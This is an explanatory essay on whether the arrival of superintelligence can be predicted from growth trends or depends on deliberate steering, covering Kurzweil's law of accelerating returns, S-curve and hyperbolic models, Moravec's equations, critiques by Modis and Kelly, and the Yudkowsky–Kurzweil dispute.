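# Can Advanced Technological Progress Be Predicted from Trends, or Must It Be Steered?

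## Four separate questions: whether, when, by what route and with what result

Technological forecasting means predicting what people will be able to build, when, and at what cost. A common method is trend extrapolation, which means extending a pattern in past data. For example, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law, and a forecaster who extrapolates it assumes the doubling will continue. Several writers have applied this kind of reasoning to the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. Some conclude that such machines will arrive roughly on trend, whatever any particular person, company or government does. Others hold that the timing, form or consequences depend on deliberate effort.

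*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this reasoning back to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a general "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction. He later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good described something close to it, which he called an "ultraintelligent machine". *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) quotes a passage in which Good reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. He called the resulting runaway process an "intelligence explosion".

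The word Singularity has no such settled meaning. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil defined it as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly (quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*). *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings from the literature, in three main groups: accelerating change, an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence, and a horizon beyond which nobody can predict anything. According to AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, people who work on AI alignment no longer use the term much. It is still used in the older debate, where it roughly means a supposed future period in which superhuman intelligence transforms human life.

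Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Steering is deliberate action meant to change whether, when, in what order or with what result people develop a technology. These are the two poles of the argument, but most of the writers below accept some of each.

### Four claims

"Superintelligence is coming" can express any of four claims, and the dispute tends to run them together:

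- **Arrival:** the technology will come.
- **Date:** people can forecast when it will come.
- **Route:** the order and form in which it comes do not depend on anyone's choices.
- **Result:** its effects will be good.

Suppose two towns face each other across a river, and the ferry between them is full every morning. Someone who studies the traffic may rightly conclude that the towns will eventually build a bridge but have no idea when, because the date depends on a vote, a loan and a contractor. If the money comes through with a firm deadline, the year becomes predictable, but the engineers will still have to choose between a road bridge and a railway bridge. Even after they publish drawings for a road bridge, it is still unclear whether it will enrich the smaller town or draw customers away from its shops.

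In 1983, Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction author, asserted that the Singularity was inevitable without claiming to know the route to it. Fisher and Severini report that he said the process that would bring it about "cannot yet be predicted" and that this did not matter.

### Who holds what

Five positions recur in this debate. Kurzweil is the best-known forecaster of the Singularity. Sandberg's survey places Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, in the intelligence-explosion group. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Their *The future of AI is already written* (2025) sets out the most determinist view of the five. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI models. The sceptics, who have no common programme, include the philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist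 Daron Acemoglu and Theodore Modis, who fits growth curves to historical data.

| | Arrival | Date | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Certain; humanity's "destiny" | Mid-2040s | Overall curve fixed, though single technologies come and go | Good; the purpose of technological change |
| Yudkowsky | Depends on what people do | Hard to see coming | Through machines that improve themselves; their design is open | Good only if people work to make it so |
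| Mechanize founders | Certain, for full automation of work | None given; people can hasten or delay it | Fixed, roughly | Good |
| Amodei | Progress "inexorable" | Soon, though people can slow it | Open to choice | Depends on choices |
| Sceptics | Doubtful | Beyond forecasting in the long run, for many | Open to accident and bottlenecks | Premature to ask |

The entries under "Arrival" refer to more than one event. Kurzweil expects human and artificial intelligence to fuse. Barnett and colleagues predict machines that replace human labour in virtually every job, which could happen without fusion and perhaps without full superintelligence.

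A writer can make one of these claims without making the others. The Mechanize founders are confident about the route but offer no date. Amodei does nearly the opposite, giving a date for at least one step while arguing that people can change the route. *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, a page of excerpts from his January 2026 essay, includes his estimate that AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor autonomously. He had already said of AI progress, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, that "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it", meaning that people can change the order of inventions, how they are used and how they are released. In the autumn of 2026, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but still rejected a stop as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The Mechanize founders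 and Amodei therefore agree that nobody can stop AI, but disagree about almost everything that people might do short of that. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects the Mechanize essay's position as "total technological determinism".

### Exponential growth and the S-curve

Confidence about whether and when a technology will arrive usually rests on a growth curve. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. With a doubling time of one year, 1 becomes 2, then 4, 8 and 16. The last step adds 8, more than the 7 gained in all the earlier years combined. Exponential growth therefore seems slow for a long while and then very fast, even though the growth factor stays the same.

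*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the arithmetic to AI. It fits the capabilities of models from 2019 to 2025 with a doubling time of about seven months, which is a little over a threefold increase each year. If the trend continues to 2030, capabilities will have doubled just over twelve times since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, making AI some 5,000 times as capable as that model. The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the seven-month doubling time holding for years beyond the data, and it is not obvious what "5,000 times as capable" would mean outside the particular measure.

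Growth in a finite world often follows an S-curve: near-exponential at first, then past an inflection point, then level. The standard form is the logistic equation, which Sandberg gives for the growth of knowledge:

X′ = r(K − X)X

Here X is the quantity, X′ is its rate of growth, r is a constant and K is the ceiling. Dividing both sides by X gives the proportional growth rate, r(K − X). While X is tiny compared with K, this rate is nearly constant, so X grows almost exponentially. As X approaches K, the rate falls to zero and growth stops.

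The table compares an exponential that doubles every year with an S-curve that starts at the same value and almost the same speed but has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 943 |

For four years the two columns agree to the nearest whole number. At year 6 they differ by about 6 per cent, which ordinary errors of measurement could easily hide, and with a ceiling of 100,000 the S-curve would still read 64. An observer with six years of data could not say whether a ceiling exists, let alone where it lies. The inflection point comes just before year 10, at half the ceiling, and by then the exponential stands at twice the S-curve. (In one of Sandberg's nine meanings the Singularity simply *is* this inflection point, the moment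 at which change stops accelerating.)

Measurements of AI currently show the same ambiguity. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tracks the 50% time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. METR found that this horizon had grown exponentially since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a simple S-curve to the same data and put its inflection point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. They also built a more elaborate model, with one S-curve for the basic abilities of language models and another for the step-by-step reasoning that developers added later. Its projections stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the data alone could not rule out either continued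 exponential growth or a levelling-off.

Later data help somewhat. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's series, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was added in May 2026. They criticise how METR estimates the horizons but do not challenge the exponential growth. That counts against the simple S-curve, which predicts shrinking gains since mid-2025. It hardly counts against the elaborate model, because the series ends before the two projections diverge.

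Some forecasts assume growth faster than exponential. Under hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the curve reaches infinity at a definite date. Thorstad, who doubts that anyone has justified such assumptions for AI, shows how much faster this is than exponential growth. With exponential growth that doubles every two years, a thousandfold increase takes twenty years. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months.

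Thorstad's warning example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model fitted hyperbolic growth to the record and implied an infinite population by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The example shows that a curve can fit decades of data and still fail badly beyond them, though not that machine intelligence will level off too. Anyone who extends a trend therefore needs some reason to think that its causes will continue.

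### Strong and weak claims

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, sort participants in the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI) by what they claim and how sure they are of it. They define AGI as AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. The main division is over whether AGI will transform society at all, a question they treat as prior to whether the transformation would be good. "Transformationalists" think it will, and "skeptics" do not believe that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak form.

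Strong transformationalists say the change is inevitable. Vinge, for example, was arguing by 1993 that accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion and the human desire for competitive advantage were together enough to guarantee it. Kurzweil, another strong transformationalist, grants that single technologies level off but holds that their successors keep the total growing exponentially. Weak transformationalists say the change is likely if certain conditions hold. Bostrom named two in 2009: that present trends in technology continue, and that superintelligence is feasible. He thought both were probable but neither was guaranteed.

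Weak sceptics accept long-range forecasting but dispute the shape of the curve. Modis is the clearest example, since he thinks the growth that Kurzweil reads as exponential is the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the levelling-off will take. Strong sceptics reject long-range forecasting itself. Boden doubts that long-range predictions about AI are worth making, and Acemoglu, writing in 2024, deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead.

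Fisher and Severini conclude from this classification that the dispute is mainly about history and philosophy, and only secondarily about engineering. This is their main thesis. They argue that every position has to answer three questions that laboratory work cannot settle. Is non-biological intelligence possible, and would people recognise it? Over what span of time does it make sense to predict technology? Do innovations outrun the obstacles to further innovation, keep pace with them, or fall behind? The answer to the third question determines whether to expect runaway growth, steady growth or stagnation. They think the strong transformationalist has the most to prove, because that position requires certainty of favourable answers to all three.

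S-curve forecasts can also be wrong. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected usage to level off at around 72 per cent. In the United States the figure has since reached about 92 per cent and is still rising. Modis had offered the forecast as notional, but the error shows that a forecaster who assumes a ceiling also has to guess where it is.

The thesis seems right about forecasts that run for decades, and less so about forecasts that run for a year or two. METR's exponential and the two-part model of Ge and colleagues give different figures for dates after July 2026, and we can use measurements to choose between them without first agreeing on a philosophy of history. Measurements over so short a span cannot show whether the same curve will hold in the 2040s, so claims about that decade rest mostly on the appeal to history.

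Fisher and Severini also point out that companies and states convinced AGI is coming have strong reasons to race for it. If AGI does become inevitable, they argue, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

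## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Henry Adams (1904), in *A Law of Acceleration*, estimated that the power the world drew from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, through both greater coal use and better engines. By his account, engines got three to four times more power from each ton at the end of the period than at the start, so tonnage doubled only about every fourteen or fifteen years. He tried the ten-year rule on ocean steamers by halving the 30,000 horsepower of a 1905 ship for each decade back to 1835, which gave 234 horsepower, and he thought this accurate enough. He concluded that at that rate every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

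The date of 2025 came from a different rule. Adams (1909), in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, divided history into phases of thought, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the phase before. A religious phase of 90,000 years gave way to a mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase of about seventeen and a half years would follow, then an "ethereal" phase of about four, and thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase instead lasted until 2000, the same calculation gave about 2025. The predicted date therefore depends almost entirely on the year Adams picks for the end of the mechanical phase, because moving that year by a century moves the limit by about a century. He offered the scheme as an experiment for physicists to correct and allowed that the limit might be a long stationary period.

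### One curve from many technologies

Ray Kurzweil's version has much better data and a proper mechanism. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that people use the tools from one stage of technology to build the next, so progress speeds up. People also spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which speeds up progress further.

As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000, in constant dollars, of 49 calculators and computers across the twentieth century. His points curved upwards on a graph where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

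Electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits did this in turn. Moore's law describes only the last of these five "paradigms". Each improved until it reached its limits. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes, for example, until they could no longer make them smaller and still hold the vacuum. Kurzweil expected chips to reach their own limit by 2019. In his 2001 talk *The Singularity*, he named massively parallel computing in three dimensions as the sixth paradigm. He was right that computing would become massively parallel, as it did in graphics processors, though most of their logic circuits still lie flat on the silicon.

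Each paradigm's growth follows an S-curve, and Kurzweil claims that the S-curves add up to one exponential. Whether they do depends on their spacing. If each paradigm levels off ten times higher than the last, and a new one takes over every ten years, the total grows tenfold per decade even though each technology stalls. But if the gaps stretch from ten years to fifteen and then to twenty, the total grows more slowly, although each new technology still beats the old one by the same factor. Kurzweil's claim therefore requires new paradigms to keep arriving on schedule, and his evidence that they will is that they did so the four times one paradigm replaced another.

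Kurzweil treats this regularity as almost immune to events. The Long Now Foundation (2005), summarizing one of his talks, noted that the dot-com boom and bust did not show up even as a blip on his curve of American e-commerce revenue. He made a broader claim in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), an exchange with Max More, an early writer on using technology to overcome human limits. He wrote that two world wars and the Depression had not disrupted the fundamental trends, and he compared legal or ethical obstacles to stones in a river.

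This seems too quick, since several machines on Kurzweil's own list exist because a government wanted them: the tabulators for the 1890 census, a British wartime code-breaking machine, and the computers for the first space launches. A smooth curve shows that the decisions behind it more or less evened out, but they could still have been necessary. Kurzweil also quotes a rival explanation of Moore's law from Randy Isaac of IBM, who thought it might be just a set of expectations and goals in the industry. If Isaac was right, the trend lasted partly because firms planned to meet it.

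### The equations

In the exchange with More, Kurzweil gave the argument a mathematical form. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to power:

V = c₁W

W′ = c₂V

Here W′ is the rate of growth of W, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the top equation into the bottom one gives W′ = c₁c₂W. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the starting value and t is time. Since V is proportional to W, computing power also grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time.

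Kurzweil's data showed the doubling time getting shorter, so he added spending. Let N be the money that people put into computing, growing exponentially as e^(gt). The growth of knowledge now depends on how much computing power each dollar buys and on how many dollars people spend:

W′ = c₂NV = k·e^(gt)·W, where k = c₁c₂

More and Kurzweil print a solution of the form (a^(bt))^(ct), where a, b and c are constants. They call it a double exponential, meaning an exponential whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. That label is wrong for this formula, because raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, giving a^(bct²), which is only an exponential of t².

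To solve the equation, divide both sides by W. The proportional growth rate is then k·e^(gt), and adding it up over time gives:

W = W₀ · exp[(k/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

This is a true double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, for instance from 10 to 20, 40 and then 80 per cent a year at ten-year intervals. With the exponential of t², the growth rate rises in equal steps, such as 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent over the same intervals.

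Kurzweil (2005) gave a correct solution to his model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. In a review of the model four years later, Sandberg still gave the solution as the exponential of t² and called it a double exponential.

The slip did no damage to the forecasts, because Kurzweil took his dates from a curve that he had fitted to the twentieth-century machines:

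calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^[6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11]

This is a genuine double exponential. Working it through gives the following values.

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2049 | 10²⁶ | 8 months |

Kurzweil puts the capacity of a human brain at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that of the whole human race, counted as ten billion brains, at 10²⁶. On his curve, $1,000 buys enough computing to match one brain around 2023 and the human race around 2049.

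The weak point in the model is N, the spending on computers. Sandberg asks why it should grow at a steady rate, unaffected by what the computers make possible. If better technology makes people richer and they spend more on computing, the equations no longer produce a double exponential and instead go to infinity at a finite date. N is also where human choice enters the model, but Kurzweil assumes that it grows at a constant rate. A model by Ray Solomonoff, which Sandberg also reviews, shows how much spending can matter. It begins when machines can do the work of computer scientists. Growth becomes infinite between four and five years later if the rate of spending on AI is high, but takes more than 21 years to do so with a hundredth of that spending.

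### How a small change leads to infinity

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought Kurzweil was too cautious about how much knowledge increases computing power. He pointed out that the gains from inventions multiply. If one invention halves the work that a calculation needs and another doubles the number of circuits on a chip, together they give a fourfold gain. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) therefore made computing power exponential in knowledge, V = e^W.

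In Moravec's model, as long as people do all the research at a steady pace, knowledge grows linearly (W = t) and computing power grows exponentially (as e^t). Kurzweil also arrives at an ordinary Moore's law, but he attributes the exponential growth to computers helping to create knowledge, whereas in Moravec's model it would have happened without their help. Decades of steady exponential growth are therefore consistent with both accounts.

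The accounts differ once the machines contribute. In the version Moravec considered most realistic, people carry on as before and computers add to their work, so W′ = 1 + V. The solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), where t rises from negative values to zero, at which point V becomes infinite. This curve is less than 1 per cent above the plain exponential five units of time before the end, about 5 per cent above it three units before, and 58 per cent above it one unit before. A tenth of a unit before the end, it is more than ten times as high. If Moore's law doubles power every two years, one unit is a little under three years, so an observer would see nothing unusual until about the last decade.

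In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) worked out how little is needed to produce an infinity. The table gives some of his cases, all starting from W = 1.

| Growth rate of W | Outcome |
|---|---|
| W | Exponential, always finite |
| W(1 + ln W) | Double exponential, always finite |
| W(1 + ln W)² | Infinite at t = 1 |
| W^1.1 | Infinite at t = 10 |
| W² | Infinite at t = 1 |

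Any exponent above 1, however slightly, leads to an infinite value eventually. Bringing it closer to 1 only pushes the date further off.

Moravec had doubts about his own starting point, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching through a growing stock of it may take more and more computation. Hal Finney objected in a mailing-list exchange, *Re: Hans Moravec*, that returns would diminish and that coordinating ever more computers and people would waste some of the effort. A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* argued that a simple "resistive term" removes any singularity, but this is true only if the resistance grows faster than the growth it opposes. Subtracting a small multiple of W from W² only delays the infinity, while subtracting a multiple of W³ creates a ceiling.

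Kurzweil rejected the versions in which knowledge becomes infinite. In the 2005 appendix, he wrote that he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and that the data matched a double exponential. He settled on W(1 + ln W), reasoning that a network's value to each user grows with the logarithm of its size. Squaring the logarithmic factor would make the result infinite again, and no twentieth-century data could be precise enough to distinguish the two formulas. Kurzweil's choice therefore rests as much on what he finds physically plausible as on the trend.

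### The figure for 2023

Kurzweil's curve gives 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023, a forecast that can now be checked. A good comparison is the GeForce RTX 4090, the fastest consumer graphics card on sale that year, which Nvidia listed at $1,599. According to Nvidia's specifications, it performed about 83 trillion ordinary 32-bit arithmetic operations per second. That is 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000, or about 1/200 of the forecast. Nvidia also advertised 1,321 trillion operations per second for AI work, but this figure counts much less precise 8-bit arithmetic and assumes that the chip can skip many of the zeros in the data. Even by that count, the card delivered only about a twelfth of the forecast per $1,000.

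Kurzweil used constant dollars, and $1,000 in 2000 was worth almost $1,800 in 2023. But a graphics card also needs the rest of a computer, which costs about as much as the card, so the two adjustments roughly cancel.

The definition of a calculation affects the result more than either of these. For machines, Kurzweil counted instructions, from additions on a mechanical calculator to the instructions of a modern processor. For the brain, More and Kurzweil multiply 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 signals per second at each connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. A signal between two neurons is not obviously equivalent to an 8-bit multiplication. In the 2005 appendix, Kurzweil gives 10¹⁶ for reproducing what the brain's regions do and about 10¹⁹ for simulating every neuron in detail. *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006) gives 10¹⁴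 as the low end of his range. In 2023, $1,000 bought enough computing to match the brain by that lowest figure, if calculations are counted in the most generous way.

Kurzweil argues that such uncertainties hardly move the dates, and on his curve he is right. Raising the estimate from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ delays the date by less than nine years. By the same reasoning, the 2023 hardware was about seven years behind schedule on 32-bit arithmetic and between three and four years behind on Nvidia's AI figure. That is a respectable result for a curve that covers 21 powers of ten since 1900.

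The comparison gives less support to the double exponential in particular. Starting from the curve's value for 2000, power per dollar doubled about every 1.6 years up to 2023 on 32-bit arithmetic, or every 1.25 years on the AI figure. On Kurzweil's curve, the doubling time falls from 1.2 years in 2000 to eleven months. Growth stayed fast, but this comparison shows no sign that it was still speeding up. One graphics card is weak evidence, and researchers have since tested exponential forecasts on dozens of technologies. But Kurzweil's later dates depend heavily on the acceleration. If the doubling time stays where it was between 2000 and 2023, a $1,000 computer equal to the whole human race arrives in about 2070 on the AI figure, or about 2090 on 32-bit arithmetic, rather than 2049.

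### Kurzweil's dated predictions

Kurzweil has also published many predictions about products and daily life. Burkhardt, in *The Trajectory to the "Technological Singularity"*, counts 147 and observes that most concern side effects of progress rather than steps towards the Singularity. In 2010, in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil graded the 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Counting the first two groups as correct gave him a score of 86 per cent.

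Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, got a very different result in *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013). He divided the same book's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and had volunteers grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Of their 531 assessments, 42 per cent were ratings of true or weakly true, 44 per cent were ratings of false or weakly false, and the rest were undecided.

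Much of the gap must come from how strictly one interprets words like "common" or "routine" in a forecast. I would trust the volunteers more because they were not grading their own predictions, though they were readers of one website and not a random sample. Some forecasts were clearly wrong, such as Kurzweil's prediction that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to their computers.

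Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the book's 105 predictions for 2019. The volunteers marked about 24 per cent true or weakly true and more than half plainly false. Since both sets come from the same book, the comparison suggests that Kurzweil's accuracy fell by almost half when he predicted twenty years ahead instead of ten. Neither exercise weighted the predictions by importance, so a wrong prediction about a gadget counts as much as a correct one about the growth of computing.

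In October 2026, it is still too early to judge Kurzweil's two remaining big predictions. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly predicted an AI that can match people at everything by 2029, and a billionfold increase in human intelligence, through merging with machines, by 2045. The 2029 date no longer looks eccentric compared with Amodei's estimate of how soon AI might build its own successor.

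However, AI has not developed the way Kurzweil expected. In the exchange with More, he derived 2029 from progress in reverse-engineering the brain, when researchers had modelled some two dozen of its several hundred regions. In 2006 he expected them to finish by about 2026, but they have not. The leading AI systems came instead from training artificial neural networks on vast amounts of text and other data. Kurzweil had partly allowed for this by calling the brain only one source of methods and a proof that the methods exist. If a machine meets his description in 2029, his date will have been right even though he was largely wrong about how people would build it.

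More doubted the dates for another reason. A double exponential might describe the invention of new technology very well, he argued, but not its adoption. Steel mills, electricity and the telephone all took decades to change the economy, and in his own work with businesses he had watched firms fail with perfectly good software because they did not reorganise around it. The slower parts of society hold back the faster ones. He placed the Singularity between 2020 and 2100, probably around the middle of the century, and thought it likely but not inevitable. (He also worried that people who regarded it as inevitable would leave the work to others.)

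### Modis and Kelly on the curves

Modis (2006), a harsh critic of Kurzweil's curve fitting, writes in *The Singularity Myth* that some of the data came from two of his articles. Kurzweil used it in the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, in charts that show milestones in the history of the universe arriving faster and faster. Modis had collected fourteen lists of milestones and warned readers that they were not all independent. One list came without dates, which he added himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list from Modis's later article, an average of thirteen of the others, and presented all fifteen as independent sources.

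This criticism seems decisive to me against the milestone charts, though the computing curve does not depend on such lists. People choose milestones with hindsight and remember recent ones best, so the lists would bunch up towards the present whether or not change was accelerating. The same data also support opposite conclusions. Sandberg reports that Modis found an S-curve fitted best, with the present about halfway up, while Kurzweil concluded that the rate of change was doubling every decade.

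Modis also objects to the computing curve. Kurzweil cites R², a correlation measure, as proof that his exponentials fit, but a high R² can accompany an obviously poor fit. Modis adds that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential forever, and that the double exponential appears only because Kurzweil divides performance by price. Performance and price each follow an S-curve, so a forecaster should estimate them separately before dividing.

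Modis then tries to estimate the ceiling. Kurzweil often speaks of the "knee" of an exponential, the point where growth starts to look explosive. Modis shows that there is no such point, because redrawing the curve on a different vertical scale moves the knee. He uses the idea anyway. Judging by eye, he places the knee at 28 per cent of the eventual ceiling for world population (or 8 per cent, if the population explosion is dated earlier), 10 per cent for American oil and 3 per cent for Moore's law. He concludes that no trend can grow more than a hundredfold beyond its knee. That would cap computers at 10²⁵ operations per second, compared with the 10⁵⁰ or more that Kurzweil foresees.

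This half of the critique is weak because it derives a ceiling from a point that Modis has just shown to be undefined, and because his examples have held up poorly. He expected world population to stop at 9 billion, well below the United Nations' later projection. American oil production rose past its 1970 peak after companies learned to extract oil from shale, which a single S-curve rules out. The new method raised the ceiling, much as Kurzweil would have predicted. Kurzweil accepts that his curves must eventually level off, so he and Modis disagree only about when.

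In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that an exponential curve looks the same from any point on it, with a flat past behind and a steep climb ahead, so people at any date could believe that the great change was about to happen. Kurzweil agrees that the curve is smooth and has no special point, but replies that the effect on the world changes. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists noticed, whereas the same eightfold growth from 10 million to 80 million transformed society. His reply is fair, but it means that the date of the Singularity depends on a judgement about when the effects become large enough, which cannot be derived from the curve.

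Kelly also cited Kevin Drum's attempt to extend the milestone chart into the future. Kurzweil rightly calls the extension "utterly invalid", because both axes are logarithmic. When a chart measures time backwards from the present on a logarithmic scale, a straight line puts more and more events into the last moments before the chart was drawn, whatever year that was. The chart can show that change sped up in the past, which is all Kurzweil claims it shows.

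He accepts extending a straight line into the future only when time is plotted on a linear scale, as it is for computing power per dollar. Even then, he adds, a forecaster has to check that technologies exist to continue the trend and that they will not saturate. Kurzweil does this at length for computing in his book. But the check is an engineering judgement about particular technologies, and forecasters have to make it again for each paradigm.

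## The objection that confident forecasts discourage effort

Max More called people who would leave the Singularity to others "Passive Singularitarians". In his 2002 exchange with Kurzweil, he declined to call it inevitable because it would take a vast amount of work and some luck, and a biological war or a cultural revolt against change could still prevent it. He feared that the idea would attract people looking for salvation, who would then feel no responsibility for the future. As evidence, he mentioned advocates of much longer lives who apparently neither exercised nor ate well, because they expected medicine to cure ageing before they died.

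Kurzweil shared More's dislike of passivity, since technology could also go badly wrong, but he did not accept that opposition could stop the trend. He cited the fight over stem cells, arguing that bans on therapeutic cloning had pushed researchers towards converting one type of cell into another without using eggs or embryos. This forecast did well. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into something very like embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. However, Yamanaka had picked his candidate genes largely from research on mouse embryonic stem cells, which the bans did not cover. Researchers could get around the bans partly because the bans were narrow, and Kurzweil had limited his claim to narrow obstacles.

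More replied that he did not expect a derailment either. He wanted to distinguish "inevitable" from "highly likely" because even a local, temporary delay can cause deaths. If a government blocks research and a treatment arrives ten years late, it cannot help the patients who died in the meantime. Kurzweil strongly agreed.

### Yudkowsky's complaint

The dispute became sharper in June 2002, after an online chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil. During the chat, a programmer asked which projects he could help with (Vinge and Kurzweil, 2002, *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil*). Kurzweil answered that there was no single project to join and that the Singularity would emerge from many thousands of smaller advances in computing, brain research and other fields. He added that only "a total disaster" could stop the process.

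A few days after putting questions to both men in the chat, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) told a mailing list in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* that Kurzweil cared only about predicting the Singularity and met any talk of influencing it with "blank incomprehension". Yudkowsky thought this was because Kurzweil was trying to prove that the Singularity will happen and will be good. On this account, saying that an action would improve the chances of either implies that without the action the Singularity might not happen or might go wrong, so Kurzweil would see any useful action as a flaw in his proof.

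The logic is sound as far as it goes, since an action can raise the probability of an event only if that probability would otherwise be below 100 per cent. Yudkowsky was less fair when he claimed that Kurzweil would never admit any route to AI except copying the brain. Four months earlier, Kurzweil had told More that it was not the only way. Kurzweil had little to offer, however, when Yudkowsky asked in the chat what he would say to the first team building a self-improving AI. He suggested "Respect your elders". Vinge said that arms races against the clock were the most likely to end in disaster.

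Yudkowsky also objected to Kurzweil's curves. On Kurzweil's dates, superhuman minds would take from 2029 to the mid-2040s to transform the world, and Yudkowsky could not see why they would need so long. At an earlier meeting, he had asked Kurzweil why AIs that think a million times faster than people would not speed up technology. By Yudkowsky's account, Kurzweil replied that this was another reason to expect Moore's law to stay on course. Yudkowsky concluded that Kurzweil was describing ordinary industrial progress, which would produce superintelligence and then continue at the same pace.

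Kurzweil's words in the chat support this reading, since he called human-level AI "merely" the means by which technology would keep growing exponentially. He could reply that computers already help design computers, so the curve includes some of their contribution. But the curve was fitted to a century in which people did most of the research, so it cannot rule out the late surge in Moravec's equations.

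Yudkowsky called Kurzweil a man with an idea, as opposed to people with a cause. But he thought Kurzweil was probably a net benefit, because some readers would go on to take up the cause.

### Three schools

On the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007), Yudkowsky sorted ideas of the Singularity into much the same three groups as Sandberg's later survey, and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

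| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so people can date new technologies fairly precisely |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything beyond that point |
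| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones | The process runs away at the speed of electronics until it meets physical limits |

The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending Moore's law to 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge's view that the future after that point is unpredictable. It also contradicts Good and Yudkowsky, who expect progress to speed up sharply.

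The difference affects how much there is to do. If technology continues along a smooth curve, people will have time to correct mistakes as they appear, as they have with earlier technologies. If the first self-improving machine surpasses everyone within months, its designers may have more influence over the result than anyone who comes later. Yudkowsky's impatience with passivity follows from his view of the Singularity, and someone who accepts Kurzweil's curves has less reason to share that impatience.

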